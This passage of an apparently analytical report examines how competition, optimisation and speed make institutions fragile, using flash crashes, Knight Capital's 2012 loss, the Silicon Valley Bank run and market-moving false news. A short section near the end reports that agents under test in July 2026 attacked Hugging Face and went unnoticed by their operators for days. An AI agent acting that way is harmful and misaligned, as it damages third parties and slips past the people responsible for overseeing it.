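Competitors can also gain an advantage by optimising more of what they do, which requires a measure. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns in the economy tended to break down when the authorities relied on them for control.

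Suppose a court has 100 staff hours a week and a full hearing takes five. It closes 20 cases a week, and the number of closed cases is a fair measure of its work. The government then makes that number the court's target. Software helps staff find technical flaws in claims, so they can dismiss a case in one hour. The court now holds 10 hearings and dismisses 50 cases. It closes three times as many cases, but half as many people get a proper ruling. Chin and colleagues call the general problem a failure of alignment between lower and higher goals, and count it among the ways people lose control.

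Stronger optimisation makes a measure less reliable even if nobody games it. Suppose a company scores job applicants, and each score is the applicant's true ability plus a random error that varies as much as ability does. On average, half of the top scorer's lead over a typical applicant's score is ability and half is luck. If the company hires the top scorer out of ten, it overestimates that person by about 1.1 standard deviations of ability. If AI lets it choose from a thousand, it gets a better employee, but the overestimate grows to about 2.3 standard deviations.

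Goodhart's law describes a tendency, which is stronger when people can easily raise the number without serving the purpose. The court could make this harder by auditing its dismissals or counting successful appeals, but such checks take time that a competitor under pressure may not want to spend.

### Tuning for the expected shock

A system can also be well optimised for its real purpose and still be fragile. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* describes systems that design or evolution has made efficient and robust against expected disturbances, but extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) gives the example of the internet, which copes well with changes in traffic volume but is very sensitive to bugs in the network software.

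Carlson and Doyle illustrated the idea with forest fires. Some parts of the forest attract more lightning than others, and each firebreak costs money. For example, suppose there are two woods of 100 hectares each and enough money for eight firebreaks, which divide each wood into equal plots. A fire burns one plot. With four firebreaks in each wood, every fire burns 20 hectares. If nine in ten lightning strikes hit the northern wood, the best plan puts six firebreaks there and two in the south, which cuts the average loss to about 16 hectares. But if the weather changes and nine in ten strikes hit the south, the average loss under that plan rises to about 31 hectares, while with four firebreaks in each wood it would still be 20.

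Carlson and Doyle also connect such designs with power laws, in which small losses are common and enormous ones occur more often than a bell curve would suggest. *Re-inventing Willis*, a critical review of power-law research, shows that in the forest model this result depends on assuming other power laws. The example of the two woods needs no power law, so this criticism doesn't affect the trade-off. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), a mathematical study, found a similar conflict between performance and robustness in networks with linear dynamics, where effects are proportional to their causes. *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms* (Nayak, Salim and colleagues, 2008) tested the idea on three models of cell division and linked the fragile mechanisms to the targets of cancer drugs in clinical trials.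 These studies don't show how strong the trade-off is in a court or a bank.

Slack protects against shocks that nobody has planned for in detail, but it costs money every day. Suppose a payments company earns 10,000 dollars a day, or 8,000 if it pays for a backup system. One day in a hundred, its main system fails. Without the backup, it loses 90,000 dollars that day, and its customers lose another 200,000 because they can't pay for things. The table gives the results in thousands of dollars.

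| | Ordinary day | Bad day | Company's daily average | Average after customers' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With backup | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Without backup | 10 | −90 | 9 | 7 |

Dropping the backup raises the company's average profit but makes the rare bad day far worse. This is good for the company but bad for society as a whole, because customers bear most of the loss. A company that keeps its backup may also lose business to cheaper rivals. Customers can switch to another company for the day if the companies' bad days fall on different dates, but not if all the companies depend on the same faulty software.

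AI may be especially prone to this kind of tuning because it learns from past data. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that firms come to trust AI because it does routine tasks well, and then give it more important decisions. Financial crises differ in their details, so past data do little to prepare AI for the next one, and it would be least reliable when the stakes are highest. A firm can avoid part of the problem by keeping people in charge of unusual decisions, but Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that firms will keep a promise to do so when speed gives their competitors an advantage.

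### What could stop the acceleration

These incentives can form a self-reinforcing loop. Faster trading leaves less time for a person to approve each decision, so firms hand more decisions to software, which speeds up trading again. Firms that profit from AI can invest the profits in more of it and pull further ahead. The loop extends to the authorities. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that central banks develop their own AI and set up emergency lending that starts automatically, because careful deliberation could come too late. If investors know that the central bank will step in once prices have fallen by a certain amount, they have less reason to run. However, automatic lending also leaves the central bank less time to think.

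As with the warning systems, this loop comes to rest if each acceleration provokes a smaller one. Rising costs could have this effect. In the two-firm race, speed is no longer worth buying once it costs more than half the prize. If it cost 6 million dollars, a firm that bought it alone would earn 4 million instead of 5 million. The speed of light also sets a limit, because no signal can travel faster. But the race can continue even as the improvements shrink, because the whole prize goes to whoever arrives first. A microsecond's lead can therefore be worth as much as a one-second lead used to be.

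Some rules, such as batch auctions, are meant to remove the reward for being fastest, and others, such as circuit breakers, limit panic. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI might learn to anticipate circuit breakers and get around them by trading in other markets. This is a prediction, and they acknowledge that such rules have contained the volatility caused by high-frequency trading.

Rivals can also agree to slow down, even if they are enemies. Schelling (2005), in a Cold War essay republished in *Dædalus*, calls for military collaboration between potential enemies to make war less likely. He notes that neither side can easily see how sensitive the other's warning system is, because this depends partly on instructions for interpreting the evidence. He therefore suggests that a richer country might pay to improve its rival's system. A magazine's introduction to his article *Meteors, Mischief,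 and War* emphasises forces that can survive an attack. Such forces are a kind of slack. They reduce what the enemy can gain by surprise and let their owner wait for better information before responding.

Many organisations aren't in a race of this kind. A hospital doesn't win all its city's patients by adopting a diagnostic tool a week before its neighbour, and it may lose some if the tool makes mistakes. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that organisations adopt AI slowly where errors have serious consequences.

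Competition can even create diversity and spare capacity. When investors hold different views, some buy while others sell, which absorbs shocks. An investor who keeps cash in reserve can profit by buying what others sell in a panic. Danielsson and Uthemann nevertheless expect AI to reduce this diversity, because financial firms buy data from the same few suppliers and tend to copy successful designs. Advanced AI is also expensive to develop, which pushes medium-sized firms towards ready-made systems from a few vendors. Whether these pressures outweigh the rewards for being different depends on how similarly the systems behave in practice.

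According to *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in living systems, evolution can favour an extra component if the disturbances it guards against matter more, given their frequency and impact, than the weaknesses it introduces. By the same logic, a delivery company that has a vehicle break down every week will probably keep a spare van. A company that prepares for a flood that comes once in fifty years may lose its customers to cheaper rivals long before a flood happens.

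## Market records: what two decades of machine-speed trading show

Stock markets offer the longest record of an institution that works faster than people can react. Algorithms traded 92 per cent of US stock volume in 2019, according to an estimate cited in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025). The public record of trades gives times, prices and quantities, but not who or what placed each order. Most of the evidence is therefore about automation in general, with very little about machine learning.

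### Price jumps faster than human reactions

After the market-wide Flash Crash of May 2010, the data company Nanex searched US trading records and found much smaller crashes, each affecting a single share and lasting about a second. The physicist Neil Johnson then studied such events with Nanex's founder and others. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) counted an event if a share's price changed at least ten times in one direction without reversing, moved by more than 0.8 per cent in total and took less than 1.5 seconds. For a $50 share, that means a gain or loss of more than 40 cents. They found 18,520 events between 2006 and 2011, more than a dozen per trading day. Some lasted only 25 milliseconds.

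Johnson and colleagues claimed that the market behaves differently at these speeds. They tested whether the sizes of the events followed a power law, as price movements often do over longer periods. The fit was good for events that lasted more than a second, but it broke down as they included shorter ones. They placed the change at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to see that her king is in checkmate, so they inferred that below this threshold people no longer take part and machines alone set the price. The version published a year later, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), calls this an abrupt transition to an "all-machine phase".

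Their explanation is that traders crowd into the same few strategies, because software that has to react in milliseconds can use only a little information. In their model, traders look at whether each of the last m price changes was up or down, which allows 2^(m+1) different strategies. With a memory of three changes there are 16 strategies, so 100 traders would average about six per strategy. When recent price changes trigger a popular strategy, everyone using it makes the same trade at once. With a memory of nine changes there are 1,024 strategies, and few traders share one. Doubling the number of traders doubles the typical price swing in the crowded market, but increases it by less than half in the uncrowded one, where many of the trades cancel out.

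The traders in this model act alike because they watch the same prices and have few strategies to choose from, not because they copy each other. That makes the model relevant to any group of AI systems that share data and designs. But the trading records don't identify the traders, so the link to human reaction time is inferred from similar timescales. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible, and that telling them apart may require knowing who traded. The model also still needed validation, judged by the standard Johnson set for models of banking.

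### When one order is enough

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, traced most of these events to market rules instead. They examined 5,140 events from four turbulent months in 2008 and 2010. US shares trade on many exchanges, and a federal rule protects the best price on each exchange from traders who would otherwise bypass it. It doesn't protect the second-best price. Suppose someone wants to sell 1,000 shares on exchange A while these buyers are waiting:

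| Price that buyers offer | Exchange A | Exchange B |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 100 shares | 100 shares |
| $9.99 | None | 5,000 shares |
| $9.90 | 900 shares | None |

The seller has to send 100 shares to B at $10.00, and sells another 100 on A at the same price. The remaining 800 can then sell on A for $9.90, a fall of 1 per cent, although buyers on B would have paid $9.99. Traders can do this with an intermarket sweep order. The exchange fills it at once without checking for better prices elsewhere, because the sender is responsible for trading at the protected prices.

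Golub and colleagues attributed 68 per cent of the events to sweep orders and 5 per cent to exchanges' automatic routing of orders, where the same gap in the rule applies. They left the rest unclassified. On 7 October 2008, for example, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 per cent in less than 400 milliseconds and immediately recovered. The fall consisted of 58 trades, and the last 57 were marked as part of a sweep order. A large order uses up one waiting offer after another, so a single decision can cause ten price changes in a row without many algorithms being involved.

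Johnson and colleagues had doubted that a market rule was to blame, because spikes were about as common as crashes. However, this argument only excludes rules that treat falling and rising prices differently, and the price-protection rule applies to buyers and sellers alike. Golub and colleagues still suspected that high-frequency traders sent the orders, because the events were so fast and ordinary investors can't use sweep orders, but they presented this as speculation.

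In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) also found that a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change in at least 60 per cent of the events they studied. Large orders were more likely during the financial crisis, which made the events more frequent. Such orders may also explain why the ten shares with the most events in Johnson's data all belonged to financial institutions. Troubled banks would attract large, hurried orders even if the events were not, as Johnson and colleagues had suggested, like the tiny cracks that can appear before a structure breaks.

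An order moves the price further when fewer offers are waiting. Henrichs and colleagues examined 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 2021. The largest price jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading, and the spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices, widened before a jump began. This suggests that traders had cancelled offers, leaving so few that even a modest order could move the price sharply. Many jumps came just after the market officially opened or closed, when offers are building up or draining away.

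Henrichs and colleagues conclude that it hardly matters whether people or machines are trading, because anyone can cancel an offer. They could see neither the traders nor the full list of waiting orders, so they infer this from the similarity of events across years with different mixes of traders. Speed could still matter through cancellations, since in 38 per cent of the events in Golub's sample the best advertised price disappeared before anyone traded at it.

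The number of events rose from 526 in 2014 to 1,461 in 2021. However, 444 of the 2021 events happened in American Airlines shares on a single day, when traders who had bet on the price falling rushed to buy (a short squeeze). The total almost doubled even without that day. But two separate years don't establish a trend, especially as the samples had only 81 shares in common.

Most of the damage was small. Braun and colleagues found that a quarter of events had almost reversed after one trade, though fewer than 40 per cent had reversed completely within 100 trades. In Golub and colleagues' sample, the average spread across all exchanges rose from 0.24 per cent of the price in the minute before an event to 0.58 per cent in the minute after. This is small-scale fragility, in which a burst of trading lasting under 1.5 seconds could more than double the cost of trading a share for at least a minute.

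### Measuring the race

The theory of the speed race predicts that firms will compete for stale prices, however small their lead over each other. Ordinary market data can't test this because they omit failed attempts to trade or cancel. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, therefore used the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic, which includes those attempts. Their data cover 2.2 billion messages about the shares of 350 large UK companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

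The study counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. Some could be trying to cancel their own offers, but at least one had to be trying to trade. Their messages had to reach the exchange so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. This limit was typically about 180 microseconds, because the exchange took roughly 150 to process a message and the fastest firms took 29 to respond to the result.

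Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute, and the average race lasted 79 microseconds. Together, the races in one share took up about 0.04 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22 per cent of the trading volume. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. In about 4 per cent of races, the message that arrived second won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

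The average race was worth only about £2. Spread over all trading outside the races, the cost came to about 0.5 basis points, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that a market design without these races would reduce investors' cost of liquidity, the ease of trading quickly without moving the price, by 17 per cent. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. The worldwide figure is much less certain than the London ones because it is extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange.

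These findings support the theory that competition can keep rewarding speed long after the gains have become tiny. Both suggest that the result is waste rather than fragility.

### Cheaper trading on ordinary days

Automation also brought benefits. *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) followed shares on the New York Stock Exchange for five years, using the volume of electronic messages to measure algorithmic trading. When algorithmic trading in a share increased, the share's liquidity tended to improve. But this didn't show that algorithms caused the improvement, since they might have traded more when a share was already easy to trade.

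In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange replaced specialists' manual updates of the best prices with automatic ones, starting with some shares and adding others over several months. Algorithms could use the faster information, so Hendershott and colleagues compared shares that switched early with those that had not yet switched. They found that spreads narrowed under the new system, particularly for large companies. The staggered rollout helped to separate cause from effect, making this much stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. However, the study measured how algorithms from 2003 affected average trading costs, so it provides little evidence about behaviour in a crisis.

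Aquilina and colleagues agree that trading has been cheaper overall in electronic markets, but add that most of the fall in costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The race for speed moved from milliseconds to microseconds later, so the savings may have come more from replacing manual work than from extreme speed.

### Who steps in when prices jump

Average costs matter less for fragility than what fast traders do when prices jump. They have no duty to keep trading and could all withdraw at once. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, examined the largest 0.1 per cent of price changes over ten-second intervals. An earlier draft used Nasdaq trading data from 2008 and 2009, according to FindKnowDo's *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*. During these extreme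 moves, high-frequency traders on average bought when others were selling and sold when others were buying. Brogaard and colleagues found little evidence that high-frequency traders caused the moves.

However, this help was limited to extreme moves in a single share. When several shares made extreme moves at the same time, high-frequency traders took more liquidity than they supplied. This may be because a firm can cover a loss on one share with profits on others, but not if they all fall. Human dealers might have withdrawn too, so the result alone doesn't show that automation made these episodes worse.

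The threshold for an "extreme" move is also modest. An average share crosses it in about two of the 2,340 ten-second intervals in a US trading day. The evidence is less clear for even shorter events. In *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*, Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) used Nanex's definition to identify flash crashes in 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010, and called the behaviour of high-frequency traders in them "ambiguous".

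### Learning algorithms in markets

None of these studies separates learning algorithms from fixed ones. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) looked at machine learning specifically in *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (Abbas, Conde Vitureira and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of its October 2024 stability report. In a summary that CNBC Africa republished, the IMF said AI could improve risk management and liquidity, but could also make markets more opaque and easier to manipulate.

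The chapter had little direct evidence to draw on. The use of AI in capital markets was still relatively new, according to Diaby and Lim's *Analyzing the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Capital Market Activities*, so the IMF turned to alternative sources such as LinkedIn's job-market data. Hiring data can show that a bank wants machine-learning specialists, but not whether their software makes trading decisions or how it behaves when prices fall.

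Even the newer evidence can't show whether markets have failed more or less often since firms adopted language models. Henrichs and colleagues published their count of ultrafast events in 2025, but the latest trades in their data are from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* suggests that advanced AI is connected to systemic risk, but bases this on earlier crashes that involved high-frequency trading algorithms.

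### From trading algorithms to language-model agents

Trading algorithms made ordinary trading cheaper, and the small failures that came with them usually ended within seconds or minutes. Large failures are rare, so the record shows far less about them. Even if a market had gone twenty years without a lasting collapse, the chance of one could still be as high as 14 per cent a year (at 95 per cent confidence, assuming constant risk).

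Crowding is the mechanism most likely to carry over to language-model agents. These agents can consider far more information than an algorithm that remembers a few price changes, which should allow more varied strategies. But if thousands of them run on the same model, they may interpret that information the same way. In Johnson and colleagues' model, adding traders with random strategies reduces price swings by at most about 30 per cent, while adding traders who oppose the most popular strategies can cut a crash to about a tenth of its size. If this holds for language-model agents, using models from several suppliers would help little unless those models made different mistakes.

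Offers can also vanish outside finance. A booking site may show thirty free rental vans, but if many agents try to book them at once, most will be gone before the slower agents' orders arrive. A company that planned its deliveries around the displayed number would have too few vans, even though each agent had responded sensibly to the listing.

Other institutions may not recover from errors as quickly as markets do. When a share becomes too cheap, traders can profit by buying it, which pushes the price back up. Nobody makes a similar profit by correcting a wrongly refused benefit claim, so the mistake may last until the claimant appeals. Language-model agents are slow enough for an official to catch a single mistake, but not necessarily thousands spread across many offices.

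Detecting such a pattern would require better records than most offices keep. Aquilina and colleagues could measure races only because the exchange stored its failed messages as well as its trades. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024), the IMF recommends requiring financial institutions to regularly map how their data, models and supporting technology depend on each other. If welfare offices similarly recorded which model handled each claim, researchers could check whether refusals rose in several offices on the day a supplier updated its model.

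## Case reports: failures that outran the people in charge

Investigators can demand account records, e-mails and computer code, so they can often find out who acted, what those people could see at the time and why nobody stopped sooner, which counts of price jumps rarely show. Investigators' reports let readers follow a failure minute by minute and separate the effect of speed from everything else that had to go wrong. The two best-documented cases, the Flash Crash and the collapse of Knight Capital, involve fixed trading algorithms.

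### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

US markets were already nervous on May 6, 2010 because of bad economic news from Europe. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), Chilton (2010) recalls that by mid-afternoon sellers were having trouble finding buyers. The crash began in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The CFTC and the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of the official account.

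At 2:32 p.m., New York time, a large mutual fund group began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its algorithm was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. A busy market can usually absorb more sales, but volume doesn't show how many buyers intend to keep what they buy. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000 a minute, it sells 2,700, even if no new investor has arrived.

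High-frequency traders were among the first to buy the futures, along with arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs also sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The futures lost about 3 per cent between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The official report compares this trading to a game of "hot potato".

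By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate on behalf of the exchange's owner, said that in the last drop several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts and the price fell by 12.75 points, more than 1 per cent, in about half a second.

An automatic safeguard then stopped futures trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed the safeguard to prevent a chain of waiting orders from pushing the price too far. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. Trading restarted with an auction, and the price rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes, according to CME Group, the exchange's owner. By 3:08 the price was nearly back to its level before the crash.

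The pause didn't cover individual shares, and some kept falling as there were few buyers for small investors' automatic sell orders. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, worth about $40 each, briefly sold for one cent.

To find out what fast traders contributed, Kirilenko and his co-authors examined the records of more than 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 as high-frequency traders based on their behaviour over the previous three days. Together, these 16 handled about a third of normal trading volume but never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they were far too small to absorb an order for 75,000. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further. But the relationship between holdings and price hardly changed for these traders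 during the fall, while it did change for slower intermediaries.

Fast traders can make a market crash worse without changing their behaviour, just as drivers who keep their usual distance on an icy road are more likely to collide. Even on ordinary days, the fast traders tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before they fell, which fits the theory that they race to trade at stale prices. They made about 34 per cent of all purchases that accepted an existing offer, but 58 per cent of those made just before a price rise.

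The conclusion about cause changed between versions of the study. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) wrote that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded. In the 2014 version, Kirilenko and colleagues again wrote that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The final version focuses on the finding that the traders' pattern of trading did not change during the crash, and avoids causal claims. It is reasonable to say that they amplified the crash, but this is inferred from the sequence of events, since nobody can test what would have happened without them.

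The large order could not have caused the crash without a nervous market, few remaining buyers and close links between futures and shares. The algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts when prices began to recover. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the whole sale took 20 minutes, so more than half of the contracts went on sale during the recovery. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that Waddell & Reed, which the press named as the seller, said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day.

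The five-second pause came at the turning point, but buyers attracted by low prices might have stopped the fall anyway. If the pause did stop it, people deserve credit for writing the rule in advance, since nobody could have decided to pause trading in half a second. Understanding the crash took much longer. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final findings to 30 September, nearly five months later.

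### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after installing a software update, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted this order to settle the SEC's case, without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault had been developing for years. One of Knight's programs, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, but didn't test the function again. Then, in July 2012, a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the old function's switch. On seven servers, the switch started a new feature,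 but on the eighth it started the old function, which kept sending orders to exchanges after customers' orders were complete.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then turned 212 customer orders into millions. Over about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second.

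Senior staff saw a huge position building up when the market opened. The account that held it had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop new orders. The screen staff used to monitor risk also fell behind because there were so many trades. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function on those servers too. Undoing the latest change may have seemed sensible, but like the operators at Three Mile Island, they made things worse because they had misunderstood the fault.

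Speed mattered only in the last stage of this failure. Knight had years to delete the old function, several days to check the servers and almost 90 minutes to read the e-mails. Once the market opened, the orders eventually cost Knight about $10 million for every minute they continued. A clerk filling 212 orders by telephone would probably have noticed that they were complete. But automation didn't make the loss inevitable, because a simple program could have compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. The SEC found that Knight had no such check.

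Knight's staff also lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The delay model assumes that an overseer's corrections at least go in the right direction, but an overseer who doesn't understand a fault may make it worse. In that case, disconnecting the system first and investigating afterwards is safer than attempting a quick repair. By the time Knight stopped sending the orders, it had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

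In 37 of the shares, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading, which gave some investors worse prices and others better ones. The market kept working, however, and Knight bore the main loss, so in systemic-risk terms this was the failure of one member rather than of the system. Knight had trouble meeting its capital requirements and merged with another trading company, GETCO, less than a year later. It also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

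### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

At Silicon Valley Bank, customers with banking apps made the fast decisions. The bank, which served many technology start-ups, announced on the evening of 8 March 2023 that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed new capital. The next day, customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected requests for another $100 billion on 10 March, and regulators closed it that morning. By comparison, Washington Mutual's customers withdrew $16.7 billion, about 9 per cent of deposits, over ten days before it failed in 2008.

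SVB was vulnerable for reasons unrelated to social media. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most deposits were also above the $250,000 limit for government insurance, so a start-up with $5 million in its account risked losing part of the uninsured $4.75 million unless it moved the money, which would cost it almost nothing. Members of Congress and journalists looking for an explanation soon pointed to Twitter, and the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee called the collapse "the first Twitter fueled bank run".

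*Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026) summarises Jiang, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru's theoretical model of this explanation. In the model, losses on assets, low capital and a large share of uninsured deposits can together produce a self-fulfilling run. Customers leave because they expect others to leave, as in Danielsson and Uthemann's model of financial panics. The run doesn't require a tweet, but customers need some way to learn about the losses.

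Social media may still have made the run on SVB faster or larger. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) compared US banks during the run. Banks that had already attracted a lot of attention on Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value than others. Twitter exposure also predicted larger deposit outflows at banks with the usual risk factors for a run. During the run, heavy Twitter attention over the previous four hours predicted further stock losses.

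The details of this finding have changed between versions. In June 2023, Cookson and colleagues put the extra loss at 6.6 percentage points, about 1.5 times the figure in the current version. An earlier abstract of *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* linked negative tweets to immediate stock losses, but the latest one reports that negative sentiment did not amplify the risk of a run. The link with attention remains, though its exact size is uncertain.

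Bond losses and uninsured deposits gave SVB's customers reason to leave, and communication may help explain why so many tried to leave on the same day. Tweets using the bank's stock symbol jumped at about 9 a.m. on 9 March, roughly two and a half hours before the wider public began discussing the bank, according to Cookson and Schiller. Investors may have alarmed each other on Twitter, but they may also have been repeating what they had heard in phone calls and private chats, which are much harder to study.

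Regulators ended the run at SVB by closing the bank, and on Sunday 12 March the US government promised to protect all its depositors. Officials had time to prepare that promise because banks were shut for the weekend, and round-the-clock payments would reduce that time. AI had no documented part in the run, but the run is one reason for warnings about AI agents that could move deposits automatically.

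### False news that moved markets

Investors can also react within minutes to events that never happened. On 23 April 2013, hackers posted on the Associated Press's Twitter account that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell by about 1 per cent within minutes and recovered just as quickly after the news agency denied the story. On 22 May 2023, a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on Twitter. The S&P 500 slipped by about 0.3 per cent and recovered within minutes, as officials confirmed there had been no explosion.

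The largest of the three moves was a rise on 7 April 2025, when a false headline claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs for every country except China. The S&P 500 had been down more than 4 per cent that morning, but rose to a gain of more than 3 per cent. It lost that gain within the hour, after the White House called the report false. Two days later Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries, and the index closed 9.5 per cent higher.

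The AI-made image had the smallest effect, so a convincing picture evidently matters less than a trusted source or a story with large economic consequences. Speed let each falsehood affect prices before anyone had checked it, but it also let the denial spread, and investors who doubted the story could profit from the mistake. The episodes were volatile, but the market was soon working normally again, so they are weak evidence of fragility. A false story would probably do more damage if nobody could authoritatively refute it, or if it set off actions that are hard to reverse, such as a bank run.

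### The agent incident of July 2026

The people responsible for AI agents may not know that anything has happened, whereas traders could at least see prices moving during a hoax. In July 2026, during a test of their abilities, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation the following month. It counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

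The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July, a week after it ended, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. Senior staff at Knight saw something wrong as soon as the market opened and then struggled to stop it, whereas OpenAI's long delay came earlier, in what Chin and colleagues call sensing. Faster decisions don't help if the people who need to make them don't yet know about the problem.

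Language-model agents are slower than trading algorithms, but nobody can follow the work of 1,200 of them at once. However, this was one incident during a test at one company, so it provides little evidence of how often agents in ordinary use cause harm that their operators miss.

### Selection, hindsight and near misses

Official inquiries, like press reports of AI failures, mostly cover days that went badly wrong. Most of the ultrafast price jumps that Johnson and colleagues counted never led to an inquiry. To judge how well automatic pauses work, we would also need to know how often they prevented a crash and how often they interrupted a market that would have recovered by itself.

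Near misses are especially easy to overlook. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that system but, according to the SEC, did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC's public order includes this smaller failure because a larger one followed. Other firms may have had similar warnings and responded well, which would make Knight less typical than it looks. Armed forces keep many of their false alarms secret, which creates the same problem.

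Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. To judge fairly whether Knight's staff should have noticed the 97 e-mails, we would need to know how many similar messages they received on mornings when nothing went wrong. The purpose of an investigation also affects what investigators find. The SEC was enforcing a rule about controls, so it looked for missing controls. A researcher studying competition might instead have asked whether Knight left enough time for testing, since it began installing the code only five days before a new trading programme opened at the New York Stock Exchange.

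One way to avoid these problems is to study ordinary periods as well as disasters. Gam and colleagues did this for banks, using US data from 2009 to 2022, before the run on SVB. Every quarter, they sorted banks into three groups by how many tweets had mentioned their parent company's stock symbol. They then measured the link between weak profits and later losses of non-core deposits, which are less stable than everyday accounts and other insured savings. Compared with the least-mentioned group, the link was 41 per cent stronger in the middle group and 74 per cent stronger in the top group. If a rarely mentioned bank lost $100 million of these deposits because of a fall in profits, a similar bank in the top group would lose about $174 million from the same fall.

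The effect appeared only when profits were worse than normal, and was larger at banks that would struggle to pay many customers at once. It did not appear in core deposits. Gam and colleagues also found the effect at banks whose finances were already easy to understand, where tweets should have mattered little if they were only spreading useful information about a bank's finances.

People may tweet more about banks that are already risky, so Gam and colleagues compared banks with similar characteristics. They also used a change in November 2017, when Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet. Banks that had attracted little attention before the change received more tweets after it, and their deposits became more sensitive to poor profits. This is better evidence of a general pattern than a single bank run. But the deposit figures are quarterly, so we can't tell from them whether customers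 left within hours or over several weeks. The study supports a link between public attention and fragility, but it doesn't test the effect of speed.

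## Simulated markets: experiments with AI traders and investors

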